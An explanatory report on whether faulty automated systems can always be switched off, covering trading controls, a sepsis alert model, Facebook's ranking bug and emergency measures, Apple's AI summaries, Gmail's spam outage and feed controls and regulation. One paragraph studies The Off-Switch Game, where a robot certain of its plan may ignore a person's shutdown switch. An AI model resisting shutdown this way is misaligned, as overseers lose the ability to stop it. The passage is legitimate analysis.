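After the 2022 crash, ESMA and national regulators checked firms across the EU. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most had controls on outgoing orders but their practices were "not always robust". Its guidance, which isn't binding, addresses several of the failures at Knight and Citigroup. It says firms should compare the running total of the small orders an algorithm sends with the size of the original order, the check Power Peg had lost. It also says that a limit a trader can override doesn't count as a hard block. Firms should consider retesting an algorithm whenever they change the logic of its kill switch, according to the guidance.

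No one can count the losses that these rules have prevented, because orders that a program rejects rarely become public. In Citigroup's case, though, automatic limits stopped hundreds of billions of dollars of mistaken orders while the people assigned to monitor them missed the alerts.

A firm may also need to stop an algorithm that another company runs. ESMA expects contracts to let the trading firm suspend such an algorithm without the supplier's consent or help.

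## Whether a faulty system can always be switched off

A common answer to worries about faulty software is that somebody can always turn it off. For a spam filter or a video feed, this sounds obviously right, and it often is. But the argument depends on five premises:

1. Someone notices the fault.
2. Someone with the authority to act decides in time.
3. The switch stops whatever is doing the harm.
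4. The system does less harm when it is off than when it is faulty.
5. Stopping the system undoes the harm, or at least ends it.

If each of the five premises held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time. The premises aren't independent, since an operator who notices a fault early also has longer to decide. Still, the argument can fail fairly often even if every premise is usually true.

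### Noticing the fault

The University of Michigan Hospital used a learned model from Epic Systems, a maker of medical records software, to alert staff to patients who might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The COVID-19 pandemic changed which patients came in and what their fevers meant, so the model was no longer suited to them. In April 2020 the hospital's committee on clinical AI turned the alerts off, as Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. They use *dataset shift* to mean a mismatch between the data that developers used to build a model and the data it processes in use.

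Nurses had complained of too many alerts. According to Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the pause came between three and four weeks after the hospital's first COVID-19 admission. The researchers counted the model's alerts at 24 hospitals, including Michigan's:

| Days since the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
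|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

Monitoring only the number of alerts would have shown little change for two weeks, because the number of patients in the hospitals was falling at the same time. By day 14 the number of alerts had risen by just 13%, while the share of patients with an alert had risen by more than half.

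Finlayson and colleagues call the Michigan alerts spurious. Wong and colleagues didn't test whether the alerts were accurate. They point out that the remaining patients were sicker, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

The model also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in Michigan's data from 2018 and 2019, according to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*. Staff are much more likely to report false alarms than missed cases, because only false alarms interrupt nurses.

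Facebook's engineers noticed a fault in the feed but couldn't find its cause. The feed normally demotes posts from accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation, but in October 2021 these posts began to spread more widely, and views of them rose by as much as 30%. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), based on a leaked internal report, reports that the surge died down after a few weeks and then kept returning until engineers fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. The fault had been in the software since 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021.

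The internal report called this a "massive ranking failure" and estimated that it had exposed up to half of all feed views to possible risks. Meta, Facebook's parent company, confirmed a bug but described five separate episodes with small, temporary effects. Its spokesman said the leaked account had "vastly overstated" the problem, according to The Jakarta Post's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022). Exposure to a possible risk is a much broader measure than harm, so the two descriptions may conflict less than they seem to. Either way, the engineers knew for months that something was wrong but didn't know what to switch off.

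Switching off the faulty part wouldn't have helped much. Its job was to demote bad posts, and without it those posts would still have spread normally.

### Deciding in time

Before the US election of November 2020, Facebook prepared 63 emergency measures to slow the spread of harmful posts. Its staff called them "break glass" measures, after the glass over a fire alarm. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from leaked documents, including a draft by staff of the January 6th Select Committee (2023), the House committee that investigated the attack on the US Capitol.

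Under one measure, *proportional demotion*, Facebook cut a post's distribution in the feed by 40% if its software was 40% confident that the post incited violence. Dean Jackson, who helped write the committee draft, explains in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (2024) that executives at first hesitated to act on such low confidence, though reaching most of the harmful posts required it. Facebook also demoted publishers with low news-quality scores and stopped recommending groups less than 21 days old.

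Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the emergency changes to the feed cut views of misinformation by at least 24%, according to University College Dublin's summary.

Facebook then had to decide when to end the measures, while supporters of Donald Trump were organising under the slogan "Stop the Steal" to overturn the election result. Some of the dates below come from the committee draft and Jackson, and others from Riley (2021), *In internal messages, Facebook staff faulted company over Jan. 6 insurrection*.

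| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2020 | Facebook removes the first Stop the Steal group, and replacements grow rapidly |
| 30 November | It stops demoting posts that match keywords about voter fraud |
| Early December | Its measures of violent incitement return to pre-election levels, and it disbands its 300-person Civic Integrity team |
| 8 December | Target date for ending the emergency measures; Facebook ends at least 34 of the 63 after this |
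| 6 January 2021 | Rioters enter the Capitol just after 2 p.m.; managers approve further measures later that day |

On 6 January, Facebook users reported posts for inciting violence about seven times as often per hour as in the previous week, according to Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response*. Facebook brought back several of the measures it had ended, but others failed at the last moment. Staff wanted to stop groups from renaming themselves "Stop the Steal", but technical glitches kept this from taking full effect, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported, citing a company spreadsheet.

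Frances Haugen, the former employee who leaked many of the documents, accused Facebook of ending the measures "to prioritize growth over safety", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amid the Capitol riot, Facebook faced its own insurrection* (2021). Rosen, Facebook's head of integrity, disagreed. In *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021), he said the company had turned some measures off gradually as the warning signs faded and had kept many in place until the inauguration. He called it "absurd" to blame the riot on how Facebook handled one part of its election plan.

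Facebook had a reason to relax in early December, since its measures of incitement had fallen. But they were poor measures of this danger, because staff were counting bad posts while a movement was growing in groups. The company's later analysis, which Riley quotes, concluded that an "early focus on individual violations made us miss the harm in the broader network".

It's much harder to say whether keeping the measures would have changed what happened at the Capitol. Members of the committee's staff write in Just Security's *Insiders' View of the January 6th Committee's Social Media Investigation* that the groups grew because a few organisers invited huge numbers of people, not because Facebook's algorithm recommended them. Changes to the feed's ranking might therefore have slowed the spread of the groups' posts without slowing their recruitment. The measures that managers approved after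 the breach came too late to affect who went to the Capitol.

### Stopping the right thing

In late 2024, Apple's newest iPhones could use a language model to condense several notifications into one line. One of these summaries, shown under the BBC's name, contained the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) criticised the error on 14 December. He also cited a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, which Apple's model had shortened to "Netanyahu arrested".

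The BBC complained in December. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple didn't respond until January, when it offered to make clearer that AI had written the summaries. After more errors and criticism, it suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. Apple released that change to the public on 27 January, 44 days after Willison's post, according to MacRumors' *Apple Releases iOS 18.3 With Visual Intelligence and Notification Summary Improvements* (2025). Because the change came in a software update, phones without the update could presumably keep producing news summaries.

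Apple had switched off one use of the model, but it still summarized notifications from other apps and now showed those summaries in italics. AppleInsider reported that the same update also turned on all of Apple's AI features by default, whereas owners previously had to opt in. More people may therefore have received AI summaries after the suspension than before it, though for fewer kinds of app.

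There is a reasonable case for the narrow suspension. A false headline under a news organisation's logo damages its reputation and can mislead thousands of readers, while someone who gets an odd summary of a friend's message can open the message to check it. But the fault was that the model sometimes makes things up, and it can do that as easily with a text about a hospital visit as with a headline.

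Later tests suggest that this fault persisted. AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, gave Apple's summarising model 900 short social situations. Its *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) reports that the model invented an association between a person and a description in 15% of them, and that 72% of those inventions followed a stereotype. A Google model a third of the size invented an association in 6%. Because the situations were deliberately ambiguous, these aren't error rates for ordinary messages. By then Apple had also brought back summaries for news apps in iOS 26, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*.

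### When off is worse than faulty

Gmail's spam filter partly failed on 24 January 2026. According to Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026), a component that helps analyse incoming mail failed briefly, and other programs responded by resending their requests. These overloaded the spam checkers, so more checks failed, which led to still more requests. An automatic monitor alerted engineers after ten minutes, but the disruption lasted 4 hours and 53 minutes.

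Gmail delivered the mail it couldn't check, with a banner warning that it hadn't scanned the message for spam or harmful software. Some messages arrived up to ten minutes late, and Google reported that none were lost. Users on the forum Hacker News described dozens of spam messages in their inboxes, and one saw the banner on mail from the US Postal Service. Because the banner could appear on both legitimate mail and spam, it gave readers a reason to be careful but didn't help them tell the two apart.

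Overload caused the trouble. Some of the forum's users blamed a bad new model and expected Google to return to the old one, but that wouldn't have helped. Engineers added computing capacity, limited the repeated requests and temporarily turned off some functions, including one kind of message analysis, so that the rest could recover.

Suppose all spam filtering stops for a day at a company with 1,000 employees. Each employee gets 40 real messages and 60 spam messages, and two of the spam messages are phishing. The usual filter catches 99% of spam and misfiles one real message in 1,000.

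| Across the company, in one day | Filter working | No filter |
|---|---|---|
| Spam in inboxes, including phishing | 600 | 60,000 |
| Phishing messages in inboxes | 20 | 2,000 |
| Real messages in the spam folder | 40 | 0 |

If employees need three seconds to recognise and delete each spam message, the company's staff will spend a total of 50 hours on it that day. They will also delete some real messages by mistake. If they delete one in every 200, they will lose 200 real messages in total, five times as many as the filter normally misfiles.

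A spam filter would have to be very faulty before switching it off became the better choice. Graham estimates that losing a real message is about ten times as bad as seeing a spam. If that is right, and a phishing message in the inbox is as bad as a lost real message, a filter that still catches 99% of spam would have to misfile about 19% of real mail, more than 190 times its normal rate, before the company would do better without it. Counting the real messages people would delete by accident without a filter would raise that threshold.

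The calculation favours the filter partly because it treats every lost real message as equally bad, however important. A hospital might reasonably prefer a flood of spam to losing even 1% of its patients' messages. Operators also rarely have to choose between a faulty filter and no filter, since they can usually return to an older model. But people who claim that software is safe because they can turn it off often seem to assume that turning it off does no harm.

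### Harm that continues after the switch

Suppose that on Monday a spam filter misfiles an email about a hospital appointment on Thursday. If engineers find the fault on Tuesday and only turn the filter off, the email stays in the spam folder. To recover it, they can run a repaired filter over recent mail and move the wrongly filed messages back to the inbox. The patient then sees the email on Wednesday, in time for the appointment.

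If the engineers find the fault on Friday, the same repair recovers the letter, but the appointment has already been missed. The letter itself may be gone if the filter deletes messages instead of filing them, or if the service has since emptied the spam folder. The sender may also have acted on the lack of a reply, for example by offering a job to someone else. Turning off the filter prevents further losses, but whether anyone can undo the earlier ones depends on how quickly people noticed the fault.

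Feeds are harder to repair because switching them off doesn't undo what people have already seen. A reader who glanced at Apple's false alert and never opened the story may still believe the alert. People who joined a group because of a recommendation remain members after the recommendations stop.

Switching off a faulty setting may not end the harm, because the habits it started can persist. In the Chinese sleep campaign, people's late-night use was still higher in the eighth week after the boost had ended.

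A fault can also affect the next model through its training data. If a bug gives some posts 30% more views, those posts collect extra likes and comments, and a model trained on that data may learn that people want more of them. Engineers can exclude data from the affected weeks, but only if they know when the fault began.

### Why people resist switching off

A spam filter takes in a message and returns a number, and it stops when its operator stops sending it messages. A scoring formula like this has no aim of staying on, so any resistance to switching it off comes from people and organisations.

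*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) examines when a robot would have a reason to resist being switched off. The robot can carry out a plan immediately, switch itself off, or wait while a person decides whether to stop it. It is designed to do what the person wants but is uncertain what that is. If it estimates a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 points to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, acting immediately is worth 6 − 4 = 2 points on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6, provided that the person reliably allows a good plan and stops a bad one, so the robot does best to leave the switch to the person. If the robot is certain about the plan, waiting has no advantage, and if it predicts that the person will often choose badly, it may do better to ignore the switch. This analysis assumes an agent that compares its options, predicts what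 a person will do and could act to avoid being stopped, unlike a spam filter, which does none of these things.

Revenue is the most obvious motive people have for keeping a system running. According to the committee draft, many of Facebook's emergency measures slowed the company's growth, which caused friction between the team that designed them and other departments. Jackson reports that Facebook dropped some of its changes to groups after an internal study found that they reduced harm but greatly slowed the growth of groups.

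But revenue probably wasn't the main obstacle in that case. The investigators writing in Just Security had expected that platforms held back to protect their profits, but they found little direct evidence of this for the 2020 election. Staff who wanted stronger action more often met political resistance, because managers feared angering the American right. This is stronger evidence than Haugen's general accusation, since the investigators had access to internal documents and interviewed staff, and the result went against what they expected.

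A system is hard to switch off when people depend on it, even if its operator wants to. Google can't take spam filtering away from Gmail's users for a week while it looks for a fault. Michigan's hospital could switch off its sepsis model more easily, because the model rarely identified patients whom staff hadn't already flagged. A feed can also become hard to switch off simply because training makes it better at holding people's attention, and they complain when it's removed.

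People who have lost skills by relying on a system are less able to take over when it is switched off. This may have happened to the Polish doctors who found fewer precancerous growths without AI than they had before its introduction. Similarly, a platform that has replaced most of its moderators can turn off a faulty system in seconds, but it can't hire and train thousands of people in time to do the work.

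Unclear authority causes delay even when most people agree that something is wrong. Michigan had a committee whose job included deciding whether to keep using a model, and nurses could complain to their own hospital. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals make such reports easy and tell staff the outcome. Facebook's employees debated the emergency measures one at a time, and the company broke up its election team before the election dispute ended. The BBC could see that Apple's summaries were wrong, but only Apple could remove them from everyone's phones.

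### The faults that nobody reports

The best defence of the original argument is that these cases are an unfair sample. Operators stop many faults within minutes and with little harm, and few people write about them. Cloudflare's monitoring program can reverse a bad release before most customers receive it. In early 2025, Meta turned off moderation systems that made too many mistakes, and outsiders know this only from a short passage in a company report.

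The bias toward reporting long faults could be large. Suppose operators have 1,000 faults in a year and stop 980 of them within minutes, while 20 last for weeks. If journalists hear about half of the long faults and one in a hundred of the short ones, they report about ten of each. Readers would conclude that half of all faults last for weeks, when only 2% do. So the cases here show that each premise can fail, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

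This defence is probably right about most everyday faults. If a new filter starts sending every school newsletter to spam, users complain, engineers restore the old version and somebody moves the newsletters back. All five premises hold here, and an off-switch is a simple and effective safeguard.

But faults that nobody notices go unreported too. The public learned of Facebook's ranking fault only because someone leaked the internal report. Sahar Massachi, a former member of the company's Civic Integrity team, asked in The Verge's article, "How would we even know?" A count of faults that engineers stopped quickly would leave out a filter that has always misfiled messages in one language, or a feed that has slowly made its users angrier.

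Operators could settle part of the question by publishing how many faults they found in a year, how long each went unnoticed, and how long they then took to stop it. The time a fault goes unnoticed matters most for this argument. Google's engineers got their alert after ten minutes, while the bug in Facebook's feed existed for about two years before the company could see any effect.

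## Controls that let users steer or switch off recommendations

Users can change what a recommendation engine does only for their own account, using the buttons and settings provided by the operator, who can stop the engine for everyone. Depending on the service, users may be able to correct a single recommendation, state their interests, reset the history behind the predictions, or refuse personalisation altogether.

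### What each control changes

| What the user does | What changes | What usually stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Presses "not interested" on a video | The video disappears, and similar videos may get lower scores | The rest of the user's history |
| Asks for less of a topic | The system gets a stated preference to weigh with its other signals | The record of what the user watched |
| Resets recommendations | The system stops using the user's earlier activity | The model, the weights and the accounts the user follows |
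| Switches off personalisation | Predictions about the user no longer affect the order | The collection of data about the user |

According to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, hiding a reel (a short video) helps the system show fewer similar ones. How many fewer depends on which reels the system treats as similar and how much weight it gives to the hide. Blocking an account sets an explicit rule, so nothing from that account should appear again, but other accounts can still post similar content.

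Some controls for stating interests are also explicit rules. Meta's *User Control* gives the example of a vegetarian who hides suggested posts with words such as "meat" or "steak" in the caption or hashtags. That filter keeps working whatever the vegetarian watches later, though it misses a photo of a steak with no caption. Topic settings are usually less strict. Trattner points out that TikTok says its topic settings don't remove a subject entirely.

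After a reset, Instagram personalizes recommendations again as the user watches and likes new posts, so someone who behaves as before will probably end up with a similar feed. Meta also lets people "snooze" suggested posts, but only for 30 days.

People seem to use the buttons on single items far more than the broader settings. In interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), 21 participants reported marking posts as "Not interested", while only three had chosen topics from a list and two had blocked someone. Some participants also changed their behaviour to influence the feed. A user might, for example, scroll quickly past a video, hoping to see fewer like it.

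### Why a stated wish can lose to later behaviour

Suppose a user of X presses "not interested" on a post about dieting, and the model raises its estimate of the chance that she would press the button on similar posts from 0.1% to 0.5%. X published a weight of −43.2 for this prediction in August 2026, so each similar post loses 43.2 × 0.004 = 0.173 points. A post that scored 0.30 now scores about 0.13 and probably drops out of her feed.

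A week later she gets into an argument under two diet posts that friends have shared. If the model now predicts that she is 3.5 percentage points more likely to reply to such posts, their scores rise by 5 × 0.035 = 0.175. This cancels the effect of her request, although she never withdrew it. X's model also bases its predictions on a list of the user's recent actions, so newer actions may eventually push the button press off that list.

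*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) examined KuaiRand, a dataset from a Chinese short-video app, and found that people sometimes flagged videos as unwanted despite watching them for a long time. A system trained mainly on watch time would count those videos as successes.

A platform can prevent this by treating the request as an explicit rule. Trattner argues that if someone removes a topic or pauses it for a month, it should stay away for the whole period unless that person deliberately changes the setting. He would let the effect of softer requests, such as "show less", change with later behaviour. The European Commission's voluntary 2025 guidelines on protecting minors similarly recommend that feedback have lasting effects and that resets be complete and permanent.

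Strict rules can also hide items a user needs, because topics overlap and software classifies them imperfectly. Someone who excludes disasters could miss a flood warning for their own town. Trattner argues that the app should show how it interpreted the request and let the user correct it.

### Tests of YouTube's buttons

The best-known test of these controls is *Does This Button Work?*, a 2022 study by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla collected data from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to video thumbnails on YouTube. When a volunteer pressed the button, the extension sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, for a control group, nothing. Mozilla then checked how often YouTube recommended videos like the rejected ones.

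Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, an interactive summary, gives the share of bad recommendations that each kind of feedback prevented:

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented | Left of every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 57 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 71 |
| Dislike | 12% | 88 |
| Not interested | 11% | 89 |

This order makes sense because a request not to recommend a channel can work as an explicit rule, and removing a video from the history deletes evidence that led to the recommendation. A dislike only adds a negative signal to any positive ones the system already has.

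Mozilla called the overall effect of YouTube's user controls "small and inadequate", Engadget reported. Some participants in Mozilla's study watched videos while logged out to keep them from affecting their recommendations. Of the 2,757 participants surveyed, 39.3% felt that the controls made no difference, according to DataEthics' *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective*. But people who install an extension to report bad recommendations are probably less satisfied than the average viewer.

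YouTube objected that Mozilla's method ignored how the controls work, according to *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*. The company said at the time that its controls don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints. By that reasoning, the "Don't recommend channel" button hasn't failed if a similar video from another channel appears. That is fair for this button, but it's a weak defence of "Not interested", which people press because they want to see fewer similar videos.

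A later audit, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), got a very different result. Researchers programmed accounts to watch many videos on one topic and then use a single control repeatedly. "Not interested" worked best, removing on average 88% of the topic's videos from the YouTube homepage. The controls had little effect on the recommendations beside a video that was playing.

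The 11% and 88% figures don't directly contradict each other, because the two studies measured different things. The programmed accounts pressed the button repeatedly and did nothing else, whereas Mozilla's volunteers went on using YouTube normally. A plausible explanation is that "Not interested" works well only when the user's later behaviour agrees with it, though neither study tested this directly.

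The 2023 researchers also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, and 44% of them didn't know the "Not interested" button existed. Both audits are now several years old, and YouTube may have changed how it uses this feedback.

### Instructions in plain language

Meta's "Your Algorithm" lets people describe what they want in their own words. Meta introduced it for Instagram's Reels in December 2025 and extended it to Instagram's main feed and Explore page in June 2026, according to Сизов (2026) in *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом*. Meta added it to Facebook on 13 October.

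A Facebook tool shows users the topics the system has inferred they like and lets them add or remove topics or type a request. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that the tool covers both the main feed and Reels. After someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post, Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about it. Meta says recommendations update immediately.

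Written requests solve one problem with the older buttons. Someone who presses "Not interested" on a video of a house fire could be objecting to the subject, the newspaper that posted it or the music. In writing, they can ask for fewer disaster videos but keep the local newspaper, which would be hard to set up in a menu. But Meta says it combines these instructions with its existing signals, so the effect of a written request could fade as that of a button press does.

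Independent researchers don't appear to have published a test of "Your Algorithm" yet, so the claim that it works comes only from Meta. Trattner suggests checking whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date, and whether "show less" makes a topic appear less often than a suitable baseline. The baseline matters because interest in a news story fades anyway. If videos about an earthquake become half as common for everyone within a month, a user who asked for fewer of them might wrongly credit the tool.

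### Who must offer an off-switch

Several governments and courts have required platforms to offer a feed without personalized recommendations, or are planning to. None of these measures clearly makes that feed the default for everyone.

| Measure | Who must offer the choice | To whom | Is it the default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Very large platforms and search engines | Users in the EU | No |
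| Dutch judgment, October 2025 | Meta | Facebook and Instagram users in the Netherlands | No, but the user's choice must persist |
| China's provisions, 2022 | Online services that use recommendation algorithms | Users in mainland China | No |
| Australia's plan, September 2026 | Social media platforms | Users over 16 | Unclear; platforms would have to ask users |
| US consent judgment, August 2026 | Meta | Users under 18 in participating states and territories | No, unless the teenager or a parent selects it |

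Two articles of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) cover these controls. Article 27 requires online platforms, except small and micro businesses, to explain the main factors that determine their recommendations and any ways users can change those factors. It doesn't require platforms to offer more than one way of ordering a feed, but if they do, users must be able to switch between them directly from the feed.

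Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommendation system, they must offer at least one option that isn't based on *profiling*, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The first services had to comply from August 2023. The option doesn't have to be chronological, so a list of the most popular videos in the country could also qualify.

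Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta for making the Facebook and Instagram feeds that don't rely on profiling hard to find, and for returning users to the personalised feed when they reopened the app. On 2 October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the non-profiled option easy to reach and to keep it on once a user had chosen it. The penalty for not complying was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal.

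China's rules took effect on 1 March 2022 and apply well beyond the largest companies. Article 17 requires services that use recommendation algorithms to offer either an option that doesn't target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch the recommendations off. If a user switches them off, the service must stop providing them immediately. Users must also be able to select or delete the labels about them that the service uses to personalize recommendations, a power that the DSA doesn't explicitly give them.

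### Australia's plan and its draft law

On 8 September 2026 the Australian government released a draft law that would give online services a duty of care towards their users. It also announced "My Feed, My Way", a scheme that would require platforms to notify new and existing users and let them choose between personalised recommendations and a feed of accounts they follow, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way*. Breaches of the duty of care could cost a company up to A$109.2 million.

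The draft law doesn't directly mention this scheme. The law firm Mallesons explains in *Digital Duty of Care* that the government would apparently introduce it through a power to require "user empowerment tools", and that the communications minister would first have to issue a separate decision. Under the current plan, the duty of care would start 12 months after royal assent, so even if the law had passed in December 2026, the duty wouldn't apply until late 2027.

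The government also hasn't published which feed people will get if they ignore the notification. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, describes the plan as making social media algorithms opt-in, but the government's announcement refers to both opting in and opting out. The consultation closed on 22 September, and the government promised to introduce the law in Parliament before the end of the year.

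### The new feed for American teenagers

The American off-switch comes from a settlement with Meta, which dozens of state attorneys general had accused of designing Facebook and Instagram to keep young people hooked. The trial began on 18 August 2026, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). On 26 August a federal judge signed a *consent judgment*, a settlement that a court can enforce. Meta denies any liability.

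PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) sets out its terms for the feed:

- Within four months of 27 August, Meta must give teenagers a "reasonably accessible" way to make a non-personalised feed their default home feed.
- This feed shows posts from accounts the teenager follows or has friended, in chronological order. Meta may still remove or limit posts for reasons such as security.
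- Meta must offer the switch within 10 days of identifying a new teenage account and every 90 days after that, unless the teenager turns the reminders off. It can't preselect either answer.
- A parent who supervises the account can choose the feed for the teenager, who then needs the parent's approval to change back.

Meta began introducing the feed in early December. Bell (2026) reported in *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* on 4 December that the option had arrived on Instagram. The option isn't available to adults. Florida and New Mexico aren't among the participating states listed in Meta's announcement of the settlement (Meta, 2026), so teenagers there have no right to the feed under this judgment.

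Reports differ on who can make the new feed the default. According to Ammon News' *US teens, and only teens, can have a 'Following' feed*, only a supervising parent can. The judgment gives teenagers that choice too, so if the report is right, Meta had until 27 December to add it for them. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* that people who choose the feed can still open the personalised one at any time.

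A feed for teenagers only also requires Meta to know who is a teenager. The judgment gives Meta a year to introduce age checks for all users in the participating states. If Meta uses another company's method, it may wrongly classify up to 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults, and those teenagers could lose the option. New users whose age Meta hasn't checked after 14 days will count as teenagers, whatever age they gave, so some adults may get the option, along with a two-hour daily limit.

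The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, opposes online age checks in general. It argues that they make adults as well as children hand over sensitive data, such as identity documents or face scans, and threaten online anonymity. The judgment reduces the privacy risk by limiting how long Meta can keep data it collects only for age checks, but people still have to give the data to someone. Offering the feed to users of every age would make age checks unnecessary for this feature.

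### Why the default matters

Many people never change a setting, so the default partly determines which feed they see. In the Science Media Centre's *Proposed 'My feed, my way' laws*, Lisa Harrison, a media researcher at Flinders University, cites a 2025 survey of 6,217 people in six countries. One in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations if they could, and another quarter didn't know.

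Suppose the remaining 55% want to keep the recommendations, and only half of the people who have a preference open the settings. If the personalised feed is the default, half of the 20% who dislike it switch, so 10% of users end up with the non-personalised feed. If the non-personalised feed is the default, half of the 55% switch away from it, so 72.5% of users keep it. The default changes the share of users with the non-personalised feed by more than 60 percentage points, even though their preferences are the same in both cases.

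Platforms' own figures also suggest that defaults have a strong effect, but these figures are hard to interpret. Meta reports that 97% of teenagers aged 13 to 15 have kept the default restrictions on Instagram's Teen Accounts. But users of that age need a parent's permission to loosen the restrictions, so the figure doesn't show how many would keep them if they could decide alone.

Users in Europe have been able to choose non-personalised feeds since 2023, but Harrison says that these feeds are hard to find and poorly explained, and that people who try them gradually return to personalised ones. They may prefer recommendations, or the platforms may make the alternative inconvenient. According to the Amsterdam ruling, one app switched users back automatically, so their return was not evidence of what they wanted.

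### What the default should be

Meta and other companies have repeatedly defended personalised feeds by saying that people claim to prefer a feed without an algorithm but engage less when they get one. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, apparently wrote a post conceding that "our sense of agency gets smaller" as software gets better at predicting what we want, but arguing that the major apps would be "significantly less important" without recommendations. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* quotes the post.

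Privacy campaigners want the non-personalised feed to be the default. In *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American research and advocacy group, called the settlement an improvement but objected that teenagers have to select this feed, which EPIC considers the settlement's most important tool against compulsive use. Meta can also keep collecting data about their behaviour. Raffaele Ciriello, an information systems researcher at the University of Sydney, makes the same objection to Australia's plan. He thinks people should get a non-profiled feed unless they ask for recommendations, because otherwise the responsibility for harm shifts to individuals.

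Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, says his government's plan is "about giving people control", but people differ in how well they can use that control. Amelie Burgess, who studies consumer vulnerability at Adelaide University, warns that the people most at risk from a harmful feed may be the least likely to notice the problem or change their settings. A clear question with no preselected answer would help people who know what they want, but it would do less for someone who answers quickly to get back to a video.

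If the 2025 survey is representative, though, a non-personalised default would give most people a feed they wouldn't choose. Jean Burgess, a media researcher at Queensland University of Technology, expects many users to go back to recommendations for that reason. She also doubts that a feed of followed accounts would widen what people see. Agata Stepnik of the University of Sydney objects that an on-off switch has no setting for people who want some recommendations alongside the accounts they follow.

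EPIC's own proposal would partly avoid this all-or-nothing choice. By default, platforms could still personalise feeds for users of any age, but only with preferences that users had expressed. A platform could use a request for gardening videos, for example, but not the fact that someone had spent an hour watching arguments. Adults who wanted a feed based on their behaviour could ask for one. A new user who hadn't stated any preferences would still need another kind of feed, and platforms would have to decide whether a like counts as an expressed preference or as behaviour.

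## What changes when personalised ranking is switched off

The argument over which feed should be the default depends partly on how losing recommendations affects people. Researchers have randomly assigned people to a ranked or newest-first feed in two large experiments, one on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 and the other on X in 2023. Both focused on politics. The X experiment also tested switching ranking on, and the effects weren't simply the reverse of switching it off.

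### Three months of newest-first on Facebook and Instagram

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta worked with academics to study its platforms' political influence. Guess and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment on ranking. They recruited American adults through invitations at the top of their feeds, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). From 24 September to 23 December, half of the participants in this comparison kept the normal ranked feed and the other half saw the newest posts first. Participants also answered surveys about their political views.

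People with the newest-first feed used the platforms less. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the average participant with the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average active American user, and the average participant with the newest-first feed spent 37% more, so the second group spent about a fifth less time than the first (1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.79). Both groups probably used the platforms more than average because people who open an app often are more likely to see an invitation to a study in it.

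People in the newest-first group spent some of the time they saved on other recommendation engines. Iyer reports that they spent 2.2 more hours on TikTok and 5.6 more hours on YouTube over the whole study.

The newest-first feed also changed what people saw:

| Kind of post | Usual share of Facebook feeds | Change on Facebook | Change on Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | +4.8% |
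| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | No decrease |

When personalised ranking was switched off on Facebook, posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed. Posts from politically opposed sources also fell, from 20.7% to 18.7%, while the share from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences rose.

Despite these changes, the researchers found no significant difference in participants' *issue polarisation* (how far apart people's policy views are) or *affective polarisation* (how much people dislike the other party and its supporters). Political knowledge and turnout were also about the same.

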